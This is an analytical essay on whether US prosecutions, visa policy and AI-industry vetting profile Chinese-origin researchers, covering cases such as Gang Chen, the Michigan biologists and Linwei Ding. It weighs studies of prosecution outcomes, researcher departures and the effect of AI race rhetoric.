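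The trial judge thought there was enough evidence that Tao had deceived his university, but none that he had cheated the agencies out of money. The appeals court held that his false statement could not have influenced any funding decision. Tao lost his job, and Wilkins reports that he is now suing the university for discrimination and retaliation.

Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an American citizen, in January 2021. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) lists the charges as wire fraud, failure to report a foreign bank account and a false statement. US Attorney Andrew Lelling said when announcing them that the allegations were "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China". MIT defended Chen and paid for his lawyers, explaining that much of the Chinese money in question was for a partnership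 between MIT and a university in Shenzhen, not for Chen himself. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later, after Energy Department officials told them that Chen had not been required to disclose the ties at issue. By then Chen, who said he was "treated like a spy", had lost his laboratory and his research group had dispersed.

Lelling's remark about loyalty is the clearest sign of prejudice in these three cases. A missing line on a grant form may be evidence of carelessness or fraud, but not of loyalty to a foreign country, and Lelling was accusing a naturalised American. The role of ancestry in the other two cases is harder to establish. The FBI investigated Tao because someone with a grudge accused him, though the accuser may have expected the FBI to believe the accusation more readily because Tao was born in China.

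Gorski and Toomey (2021), two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that prosecutors in the Hu and Tao cases turned employment disputes and administrative matters into crimes. They say the problem began before 2018. In 2015 prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sharing the design of a device called a pocket heater with Chinese colleagues. The prosecutors dropped the case after experts explained that the drawings in his emails showed something else.

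Other disclosure cases were much stronger. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a Thousand Talents contract with a university in Wuhan worth up to $50,000 a month, and lied to investigators about it. A jury convicted him on six counts in December 2021. His case shows that prosecutors did charge a white scientist when they had good evidence, but it doesn't show whether they would have charged one on evidence as thin as they had against Hu.

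### Why the department ended the programme

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a three-month review. He said that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard to investigate and prosecute conduct linked to China, or viewed people with Chinese family ties differently. He still described the Chinese government as a threat that "stands apart" from the others, and said he believed that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. He replaced the initiative with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

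Olsen treated bias as a perception and did not say that it had occurred. But he also changed the handling of academic cases. His division would now supervise them and consider whether the scientist had acted deliberately, whether the omission had mattered, and whether the case had any connection to national or economic security. Scientists who corrected their earlier forms would be less likely to face charges. These changes suggest he thought some of the earlier cases should not have gone to court. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech-enabled threats* (2022) notes that the decision followed defeats in prominent cases.

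Critics thought the programme itself was flawed, not just how it appeared. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that there was "scant evidence" that it had uncovered enough illegal activity to justify it. Lewis, a law professor, objected to building any programme around a country. She argued that people should be prosecuted and punished for what they did, not for a connection to China that they share with other defendants. Some Republicans, by contrast, accused the administration of giving up a useful programme to please activists. Members of Congress have since tried to revive it.

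### What the 88 percent figure can show

Of the 148 defendants in MIT Technology Review's database, 130, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage, while Chinese Americans are about 1.5 percent of the American population. The comparison is misleading because the department set up the programme to pursue conduct linked to China. People born in China are more likely to have colleagues, job offers and relatives there, and Chinese recruiters have concentrated on them. The list of defendants would therefore have been skewed even if every prosecutor had been fair. Similarly, when the FBI pursued gun-running to the Irish Republican Army in the 1980s, it looked mostly at Irish Americans.

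Inferring profiling requires knowing what share of all the people who did the same thing were of Chinese heritage. For the grant cases, that means everyone who hid a post or funding from a Chinese institution, including those who were never caught. If 88 percent of them were of Chinese heritage, a fair programme would produce the same figure. If 50 percent were, ancestry probably influenced whom officials pursued. Nobody knows the actual share, because researchers who hid their ties successfully are not in any database.

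In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign funding. These investigations were separate from the China Initiative, though some led to criminal cases. *Science* reported in 2023 that 81 percent of the 246 scientists under investigation were Asian, and that more than 40 percent had lost their jobs. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) provide a rough comparison in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They identified about 35,000 senior life scientists in the US who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and estimated from surnames that 28.5 percent were Asian.

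The large gap between 28.5 and 81 percent doesn't measure bias, because writing one paper with a colleague in Shanghai is very different from holding a second job there, and scientists of Chinese origin were much more likely to be offered such jobs. But the comparison does rule out one defence of the NIH, that scientists who work with China are mostly Asian anyway. The agency would instead have to show that the more serious arrangements were concentrated among Asian scientists. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

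Comparing scientists who hid ties to China with scientists who hid ties to Germany would not settle the matter either, because it would test whether the government singles out China, which it might have good reasons to do, rather than whether it singles out people by ancestry.

### Evidence from trade secret cases

Researchers have tried to get around the missing benchmark by looking at what happened to people after prosecutors charged them. Kim collected 190 Economic Espionage Act cases with 276 defendants, and used their names to estimate their ancestry. He counted a defendant as possibly innocent if a jury acquitted, if prosecutors dropped all charges, or if the only conviction was for something like a false statement during the investigation. Defendants with Chinese names did worse than those with Western names before and after conviction, and more of them were possibly innocent:

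| Kim's measure, 1996–2020 | Chinese names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Got a summons instead of an arrest | 22% | 62% |
| Denied bail | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Department issued a press release | 83% | 51% |
| Possibly innocent | 25% | 11% |
| Average sentence | 27 months | 12 months |

The finding on sentencing is the weakest of these. Kim could not control for the value of the stolen secrets, and he acknowledges that Asian defendants may have taken more valuable ones. The difference in bail may partly reflect a reasonable worry that defendants would flee to a country that doesn't extradite its citizens, though Kim found that only one of 249 defendants released on bail had fled. Press officers may have thought that cases involving China were more newsworthy, but a reader who relied on the department's announcements would still have overestimated how much of this crime people with Chinese names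 commit.

The share of possibly innocent defendants is more telling. In *Red Scare?*, the economists Fang and Li (2021) built a formal test around this idea. They reasoned that prosecutors who are prejudiced against a group will charge its members on weaker evidence, so more of those cases should fail in court. The test is useful because it doesn't require knowing how many people in each group actually steal secrets. In their sample of 253 cases, 30 of the 99 Chinese-named defendants whose cases had closed (30.3 percent) won a dismissal or acquittal, compared with 39 of 215 other defendants (18.1 percent).

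Fang and Li explain that average failure rates can differ without any prejudice. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone they have at least a 60 percent chance of convicting. In one group, half of the cases have a 95 percent chance of success and half have a 65 percent chance, so 20 percent fail. In another group, every case has a 65 percent chance, so 35 percent fail. The failure rates differ even though prosecutors applied the same rule to both groups. Fang and Li tried to account for this by looking only at borderline cases, where they found a similar gap of 12 percentage points. But they identified borderline cases partly by how the cases ended, for example in probation, which makes this check less convincing.

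Fugitives could also distort the result. Of the 33 defendants who had fled or stayed out of reach, 24 had Chinese names. If most of them were guilty, leaving them out makes Chinese-named defendants as a group look more innocent than they were. Counting every fugitive as guilty cuts the gap from about 12 points to 7, but that assumption is surely too harsh, since innocent people also flee. Fang and Li describe a software engineer who jumped bail in 2004, a year before prosecutors dropped the charges against his two co-defendants. They also compared Chinese Americans only with other American citizens, since citizens have less reason to flee abroad, and found a gap of 13 points.

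Another possible explanation is that cases involving China are harder to prove. Witnesses may be in China, and intelligence agencies may let a case collapse rather than reveal a source in court. The best test would compare Chinese-named defendants with others accused of stealing for China, but only 17 of the 183 defendants in such cases had Western names, too few for a reliable answer. These studies give fairly good evidence that prosecutors brought weaker cases against people with Chinese names, but less reason to think that prejudice was the cause.

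General alarm about Chinese spying is a more likely cause of these disparities than anything politicians said about an AI race, because the disparities came first. Kim found that people of Chinese descent were 16 percent of defendants from 1996 to 2008 and have been the majority since 2009, eight years before the race narrative took hold. Fang and Li found no clear difference in dismissals before 2012, and the gap opened around the time President Obama promised to do more about Chinese espionage.

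### The arithmetic of searching for rare offenders

Even investigators without any prejudice would mostly suspect innocent people if they searched a large population for a few offenders. If 20 of 100,000 researchers were secretly passing on technology, investigators might screen all of them by searching travel records and co-authors. An extraordinarily good screen might catch 90 percent of offenders and wrongly flag only 1 percent of everyone else. It would catch 18 of the 20 offenders but also flag about 1,000 innocent researchers, so fewer than 2 percent of the people it flagged would be guilty.

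Someone who favours profiling could reply that it makes sense to search where offenders are more common. Suppose that 10,000 of these researchers are of Chinese origin, and that they include 15 of the 20 offenders. Investigators who screened only this group would flag about 14 offenders and 100 innocent people, so about 12 percent of their suspects would be guilty. This improvement is the best argument for profiling. But 9,985 of the 10,000 would still be innocent, everyone wrongly suspected would come from one group, and the screening would miss the five offenders outside it. A foreign intelligence service that noticed the pattern would recruit people from outside the group.

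Investigators can do much better without using ancestry. If they put the original thousand or so suspects through a second, independent check that was just as accurate, about 16 offenders and 10 innocent people would remain. This only works if investigators drop the people the second check clears. The FBI surveilled Hu for nearly two years and found no spying, but prosecutors charged him with something else.

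The harm also depends on what happens to the people a screen flags. An innocent scientist who is privately asked to correct a form might spend an afternoon on it, but an arrest can end their career even if prosecutors later drop the charges.

### Effects on scientists

By early 2022, many Chinese-origin researchers at American universities were frightened. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 of them conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute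 to American leadership in science.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin researchers in general. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and professional associations, so people who felt threatened were more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this. The government was also only one source of fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent of respondents cited investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had increased during the pandemic. The survey is good evidence that fear was common, but not of exactly how common it was or how much the China Initiative added to it.

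The same researchers also tried to measure how many scientists left. They searched a database of publications for people with Chinese surnames who had begun their careers at American institutions and later published only from institutions abroad. In the published version of their study, departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75 percent increase after 2018, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China.

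The yearly figures in the earlier version, which cover only moves to China, are less dramatic. They rose from 370 in 2010 to 1,062 in 2018, about 14 percent a year, and then to 1,490 in 2021, about 12 percent a year. After the programme began, the average yearly increase was larger, but the percentage growth rate was not higher. The pandemic may have hidden some of the effect by making it harder to move. China was also attracting scientists with money and prestige throughout this period. The China Initiative plausibly pushed some people out, but these data can't show how many.

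Jia and colleagues' study of the NIH investigations has a better design because it includes a comparison group. It follows life scientists who had published with colleagues in China and 78,000 others whose foreign co-authors all came from elsewhere. After 2018, the scientists with co-authors in China published about 2 percent fewer papers than the other group's trend would predict, and citations to their work fell by about 10 percent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. The researchers can't tell whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite it. They also can't fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of other tensions between the two countries.

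Among scientists with Chinese co-authors, citations to NIH-funded work fell by about 7 percent more for Asian scientists than for non-Asian scientists, though the difference across all their work was close to zero. So most of the measurable damage came from having ties to China, whatever the scientist's ancestry. But of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed, the few who felt largely unaffected were not of Chinese heritage. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues who "may feel targeted and alienated".

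Few of the best-known cases involved AI, but at least one prominent AI researcher left the United States during these years. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, became dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. Xie and colleagues mention an article, popular on Chinese social media, that thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending scientists like him home. The article shows how some people in China saw the programme, but it isn't evidence of why Zhu left. Chinese universities were also offering leading AI researchers a lot to return.

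## Suspicion of Chinese-origin researchers in the AI field since 2025

Supporters of the China Initiative in Congress tried to revive it through a spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year, but the attempt failed in January 2026. More than 1,000 professors, scientists and university advocates had opposed it (Chemistry World, *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails*), as had 82 civil rights organisations (Samson, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, 2026). The Justice Department has no official programme of this kind, but some lawyers think it is running one unofficially.

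Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended the MIT engineer Gang Chen, told an online panel in June 2026 that the US was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, though most had not led to charges, as Seth reported in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (2026). Fisher is well placed to notice a change because worried researchers call him, but he can't tell from his own clients how many investigations there are nationally or how many rest on good evidence.

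Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said the authorities now prefer civil enforcement to criminal prosecution because it is less visible and works better. In a civil case over a false grant application, the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and it can claim three times its losses. Universities usually settle. If Zhu is right, outsiders will find it harder to measure bias than they did for the China Initiative. Economists inferred bias in that program partly from how often prosecutors lost, and settlements produce no verdicts.

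### The Michigan and Indiana cases

Few of the best-known cases since 2025 concern AI. Most of the accused were junior biologists on temporary visas:

| Researcher | Field | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunqing Jian, Michigan | Plant biology | Smuggling a crop fungus | Guilty plea; deportation after five months in custody |
| Chengxuan Han, Michigan | Biology | Smuggling roundworm material, false statements | No-contest plea; deportation after three months in jail |
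| Xu Bai and Fengfan Zhang, Michigan | Biology | Conspiring with Han | Charges dropped after more than three months in jail |
| Zhiyong Zhang, Michigan | Biology | False statements about Han | Charges dropped after more than three months in jail |
| Youhuang Xiang, Indiana | Plant biology | Smuggling *E. coli* DNA | Guilty plea; deportation |
| Chuan Wang, Michigan | Drones | Hiding military work from visa officials | Accused in May 2026 |
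| Linwei Ding, Google | AI | Trade secret theft and economic espionage | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned |

"Researching While Chinese", an investigation by *Science* magazine, traced the Michigan cases to an airport search in July 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which summarised the investigation, campaigns against the prosecutions, so its descriptions deserve less trust than its dates. Border officers in Detroit stopped Jian's boyfriend, who was carrying samples of a fungus that damages wheat and barley. The FBI found messages about Jian on his phone and later questioned her and took her phone too. Agents arrested Han a week after Jian. The three men in the same group of cases had worked in the laboratory that Han was coming to join.

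In the Department of Justice's *Three Chinese National Scholars from University of Michigan Laboratory Charged* (2025), Jerome Gorgon, the chief federal prosecutor in Detroit, described an "alarming pattern of criminal activities committed by Chinese Nationals". When agents arrested Han, Gorgon had called her "this alien from a science and technology university in Wuhan", according to the department. But four of the five biologists charged at Michigan had ties to a single laboratory, which suggests a problem with how its members shipped samples. Gorgon also grouped cases by nationality, although the department had said when it closed the China Initiative that it would stop doing so.

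The danger posed by the material is also disputed. Officials called Jian's fungus a threat to American farming, but White (2026) reports in *China's government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms* that Roger Innes, an Indiana University plant biologist who reviewed the evidence for her lawyers, found no risk to anyone in the United States. The packages in the other Michigan cases contained mostly tiny, transparent worms that biologists commonly study. A lawyer for one of the men said that Han had probably mislabelled them to avoid delays. Researchers must declare such material even when it is harmless, so its harmlessness doesn't clear Han, but it does make months in jail look disproportionate.

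A judge dismissed the charges against the three men in February 2026, at the Justice Department's request. Their lawyers credited the Chinese consulate in Chicago, and one had heard that the two governments were holding "serious talks" about his client. Prosecutors would not comment. A dismissal for diplomatic reasons is hard to reconcile with Gorgon's claim that the men were part of a threat to "our collective security", though it doesn't show that they were innocent.

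Xiang, the Indiana biologist, worked for Innes. FBI agents arrested him on 25 November 2025, the same month that Innes's letter in defence of Jian reached a federal court, and Innes told the Indiana Daily Student (2026) that the timing was "not a coincidence". Indiana Public Media (2026) reported that the case followed a tip from the FBI in Detroit. According to the World Socialist Web Site's summary, the tip concerned packages from China to people in Indiana who studied wheat disease. Agents who had just finished with Jian might well have looked for similar packages in her field, which would be a more innocent explanation for the timing.

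Innes told *Science* that during the search that followed, agents took a notebook of seeds from his laboratory because it had Chinese writing in it. If his account is accurate, the agents treated a language as grounds for suspicion, which is closer to profiling than anything else in the Indiana case.

In May 2026 the university locked Innes out of his laboratory at the request of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), one of his funders, according to Science's *After USDA request, Indiana plant biologist locked out of lab by school* (2026). Scholars at Risk (2026), a group that defends academic freedom, raised the possibility of retaliation. The laboratory later reopened, but the USDA told WRTV, an Indianapolis television station, that its investigation was still active. Punishing a scientist for defending a colleague would be a serious abuse, but the punishment would be for his speech,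 not anyone's ancestry.

In *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*, Terrill (2026) reports that investigators say Chuan Wang claimed modest jobs on his visa applications when he was publicly known in China for his military drones. This allegation is more serious than one of mislabelling a package. If the investigators are right, he lied about the kind of work that visa officers ask about, and an applicant from any country could expect trouble for that.

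Seth reports that Danhao Wang, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after federal officers questioned him. The order of events doesn't establish why he died or whether the officers suspected him of anything.

### Visas

Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to China's military, under an order that Trump signed and Biden kept. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio went much further and promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". But two weeks later, during trade negotiations, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and by August he was talking about admitting 600,000.

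The 2020 order restricts people by both nationality and institution. It applies only to Chinese citizens, not to Chinese Americans, and most Chinese citizens can still apply for visas. Rubio's announcement was much vaguer. The Chinese Communist Party is so large that many students have a parent or an uncle with "connections" to it, and AI would presumably count as a critical field. A student had no way to show that the announcement didn't apply to them.

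### Linwei Ding and the theft of Google's AI secrets

Chinese companies have benefited, or stood to benefit, from real thefts of American AI technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential documents about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. According to Courthouse News, he pasted the information into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The government counted 1,255 documents.

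Meanwhile Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

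After the verdict, an FBI official said Ding had betrayed the United States and his employer in "today's high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence", and that he had stolen "on behalf of China's government". In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he upheld the theft convictions.

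The government's best evidence of espionage was Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing power. Prosecutors also argued that he hoped to work with two state-controlled organisations. Chhabria read the same evidence as a sales pitch. He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He concluded that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

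The ruling matters less for security than for how people describe the case. Google's designs could have helped the Chinese state whatever Ding intended, because officials can pressure any company in China. But Ding was a thief who wanted to get rich in China, and the FBI official's statement described him as serving China in a contest between nations, which the trial evidence didn't support.

Anthony Levandowski, another former Google engineer, downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before starting a company that Uber bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors had no reason to accuse him of espionage, since no foreign government was involved. A judge sentenced him to eighteen months, though Trump later pardoned him. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received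 a year minus a day, so there is no sign that the court punished him more harshly for being Chinese.

Ding accused prosecutors of improperly excluding jurors of Chinese descent from his trial, but the judge rejected the claim, according to Eslinger's *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

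### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 the AI field argued over whom to exclude from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference run by a foundation in California. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a Treasury Department search tool. The tool covers more kinds of sanctions than the conference has to obey, so the rule appeared to exclude companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

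The rule angered many researchers, especially in China. Some senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, and a leading Chinese computing society urged its members to disengage, according to Caixin Global (2026). China's largest federation of scientists and engineers announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The federation accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as translated in Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

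On 27 March the organisers apologised. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and replaced the link with one to a narrower list. NeurIPS still has to obey American sanctions law (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026). Three weeks later, The Wire China (2026) reported that the backlash was "still rippling through Chinese academia".

Even the original rule excluded people because of where they worked. A Chinese citizen at Stanford could have submitted a paper, but a Norwegian at Huawei could not. So the rule wasn't profiling, though there were other good reasons to object to it. A sanction on a company is no evidence of whether one of its engineers has written a good paper on image recognition, and openly published research gives away no secrets. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review for the conference because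 she thought the rule harmed researchers on the basis of "arbitrary determinations by the U.S. government". She was objecting to American power over science, as scientists from other countries also do. Until 2004, the US Treasury required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under American embargo, such as Iran and Cuba.

Such a rule can still lead to suspicion based on ancestry if people apply it carelessly. Few reviewers know which sanctions apply to which Chinese institutions, so a cautious reviewer might avoid any paper with Chinese names on it, and the authors would never learn why. A short, exact list of the affected institutions reduces that risk.

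### Vetting at AI companies and Yao Shunyu's resignation

AI companies have good reason to worry about theft by insiders, since the files that define a trained model can fit on a few portable drives. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese spying. The companies publish little about their screening, so there is no good evidence on whether they treat Chinese-origin applicants fairly.

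Under American export rules, showing certain controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. A chip designer may need a licence before a Chinese citizen can join a project. But the rule doesn't cover permanent residents or naturalised Americans, and civil rights law forbids most discrimination by national origin. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's allegations that its export checks had discriminated against immigrants with the right to work. Companies that find the rules confusing may be tempted to pass over anyone who might need a licence.

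A company could have caught Ding without considering his nationality. He moved large amounts of confidential material to a personal account and secretly ran another business. Prosecutors also alleged that he had a colleague scan his badge to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China. Checks for behaviour like this would apply to everyone and would also have caught Levandowski.

Some people think AI companies worry too little about espionage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company's human resources staff had called his concern about Chinese Communist Party espionage racist. OpenAI denied that it had fired him for raising security concerns. If his account is accurate, fear of seeming prejudiced can get in the way of ordinary security.

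Yao Shunyu, a physicist who worked on Anthropic's Claude models for almost a year, resigned in September 2025, two weeks after the company announced its limits on Chinese-owned customers. He is not the former OpenAI researcher of the same name who joined the Chinese company Tencent. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), he attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially one that called China an "adversarial nation", and the rest to internal matters that he could not disclose.

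Yao's post, which critics of the race narrative often cite, supports a fairly narrow point. It shows that hawkish framing helped lead a researcher to leave an American AI company that presumably wanted to keep him. That loss matters even if the framing was accurate and no one profiled him. Yao didn't say that anyone at Anthropic had treated him with suspicion. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with the statement, and he still recommended the company to physicists who want to start in AI. His next job was at Google DeepMind, not in China.

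### How many top researchers have left

Critics of the race narrative and some hawks both fear that the United States is driving Chinese AI researchers back to China. The best data come from Sheehan and Zhuang's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). From an existing sample of 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019, it tracked the 100 who had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

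This is strong evidence that there was no exodus of established researchers. The share who stayed is close to the roughly 90 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates who have historically remained in the United States, even though the period covers most of the China Initiative, the pandemic and the start of Trump's second term. With only 100 people, the true share for researchers of this kind could plausibly be about seven points higher or lower, but even the low end would not be an exodus. The result is also compatible with the rise in departures that other researchers found across all fields, because departures can triple while most people stay.

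The 87 were not necessarily content. Sheehan and Zhuang also cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of Chinese university researchers felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Many people who feel under suspicion in a country stay because they have a mortgage, a laboratory and children at school there. 2025 is also too early to show any effect of the Michigan and Indiana cases.

The ten who went to China are important despite their small number. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Yang's return is a loss for American companies, but Sheehan and Zhuang give no indication that suspicion drove him out. By 2023 a talented researcher could raise a lot of money in China to build advanced models, which had not been true a decade earlier.

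There is better evidence that the United States has a problem attracting new researchers. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of sampled NeurIPS authors working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. The American share fell even though the proportion of authors who came from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half. More of China's best young researchers were evidently staying at home. American visa delays and suspicion probably contributed, as did China's closed borders during the pandemic and its much improved universities and companies, but these figures don't show how much each mattered.

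### Whether race rhetoric feeds profiling

The claim that AI race rhetoric contributes to profiling depends on a chain of causes:

1. Politicians and companies describe Chinese AI as a danger to the United States.
2. Their audience becomes more afraid of the Chinese state.
3. Some of that fear attaches to people of Chinese descent.
4. Officials and employers then investigate or reject those people on weaker evidence than they would require for others.

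The rhetoric exists, and it probably affects how people see Beijing. It is less certain whether fear of the Chinese state becomes suspicion of individuals, and whether anyone with power acts on that suspicion.

One in five American adults thinks Chinese Americans are a threat to society, according to a survey by The Asian American Foundation that Samson cites. Earlier surveys in the same series asked whether Asian Americans are more loyal to their countries of origin than to the United States. The share who thought so rose from 20 percent in 2021 to 33 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Few Americans were thinking about an AI race then, so the pandemic is a more likely cause. AI rhetoric might have contributed to the smaller rise afterwards, but so might the Chinese spy balloon of 2023 or the argument over TikTok.

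An experiment would be more informative than a poll. Researchers could randomly assign Americans to read an article about the threat from Chinese AI, the same article with Russia in place of China, or an article about gardening. Everyone would then judge an identical job application from an engineer with a Chinese, Russian or English name. If the article about China made people harsher only towards the applicant with the Chinese name, fear of the Chinese state would have spread to individuals. The effect would not be specific to Asians if the article about Russia likewise made people harsher only towards the applicant with the Russian name. No published experiment appears to have tested AI race messages in this way.

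The closest evidence again comes from the pandemic. In 2022 the economists Cao, Lindo and Zhong studied anti-Asian incidents after Trump's first tweets about the "Chinese virus". Incidents rose much more in counties that had voted for him in 2016 than in those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. This makes it fairly plausible that a leader's words can cause hostility towards Asian Americans. But a phrase that blames China for a deadly disease is more inflammatory than a speech about computer chips, and harassing strangers is different from deciding, as an FBI agent, whom to investigate.

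Officials' explanations offer a more direct test, though people don't always give their real reasons. In the Justice Department's announcement about the three Michigan men, officials mentioned agriculture, national security and abuse of the visa system, but not AI or a technology race. In June 2025 the Republican congressmen Moolenaar, Walberg and Babin (2025) wrote to the University of Michigan about "concerning patterns of CCP-affiliated researchers". They cited the smuggling arrests, a researcher's positions at Chinese universities, and Han's role as secretary of a Party branch for graduate students. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) gave the same reasons that day in a letter to the two main federal science funders.

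Others did connect the biology cases with technological rivalry. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a hawkish think tank, argued that the arrests showed the dangers of unvetted collaboration as Beijing tries to overtake the United States in science and technology. Brian Babin, one of the congressmen who signed the Michigan letter, has also promoted the AI race narrative. So suspicion of Chinese-origin researchers and race rhetoric do occur together, sometimes in the same politician. The rhetoric may cause the suspicion, or a general distrust of China may cause both.

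If AI rhetoric were the main cause, the cases should be concentrated in AI, but most involve worms, fungi and bacteria. Critics could fairly reply that AI researchers mostly work for companies, where suspicion might mean that a candidate is not offered a job. Such decisions are hard to detect without public information about vetting, so the claim currently has little evidence in AI, the field where it should be strongest.

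General immigration policy explains some of what has happened, since the second Trump administration has been strict with foreign scholars from many countries. In February 2025 border officers in Boston detained Kseniia Petrova, a Russian researcher at Harvard, over undeclared frog embryo samples, and prosecutors later charged her with smuggling. In June 2026 investigators accused two scientists of bringing 113 vials through the Detroit airport where the Michigan cases had begun, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Scientists Accused Of Smuggling Contagious Pathogens From Africa Into US* (2026). The $100,000 fee that Trump imposed on new skilled-worker visas in September 2025 affects Indians most, because they receive the large majority of those visas. A Chinese biologist with mislabelled samples would probably have been in trouble under this administration even without talk of an AI race.

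Harsh policy towards everyone doesn't explain why Gorgon talked about "Chinese Nationals" as a group, or why a notebook with Chinese writing would interest the FBI. Actual espionage explains more of this. The Department of Justice's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen, whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport in September, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Earlier that year, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. Investigators who handle such cases will naturally think of China first, and may then suspect people against whom they have no evidence. The jokes that Asian American women in technology reported after the Nvidia allegation suggest that the public does the same. In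 both situations, a spying case triggers the suspicion, rather than a speech about winning at AI.

Race rhetoric can still make this worse by raising the stakes. The FBI's statement about Ding is the best example, because the official used the race to explain why the theft mattered and then attributed it to China's government. An agent who thinks the country's future depends on AI may reasonably accept more false alarms, and Chinese-origin researchers would bear most of them. This is plausible, but no case in the public record shows it happening to an innocent AI researcher.

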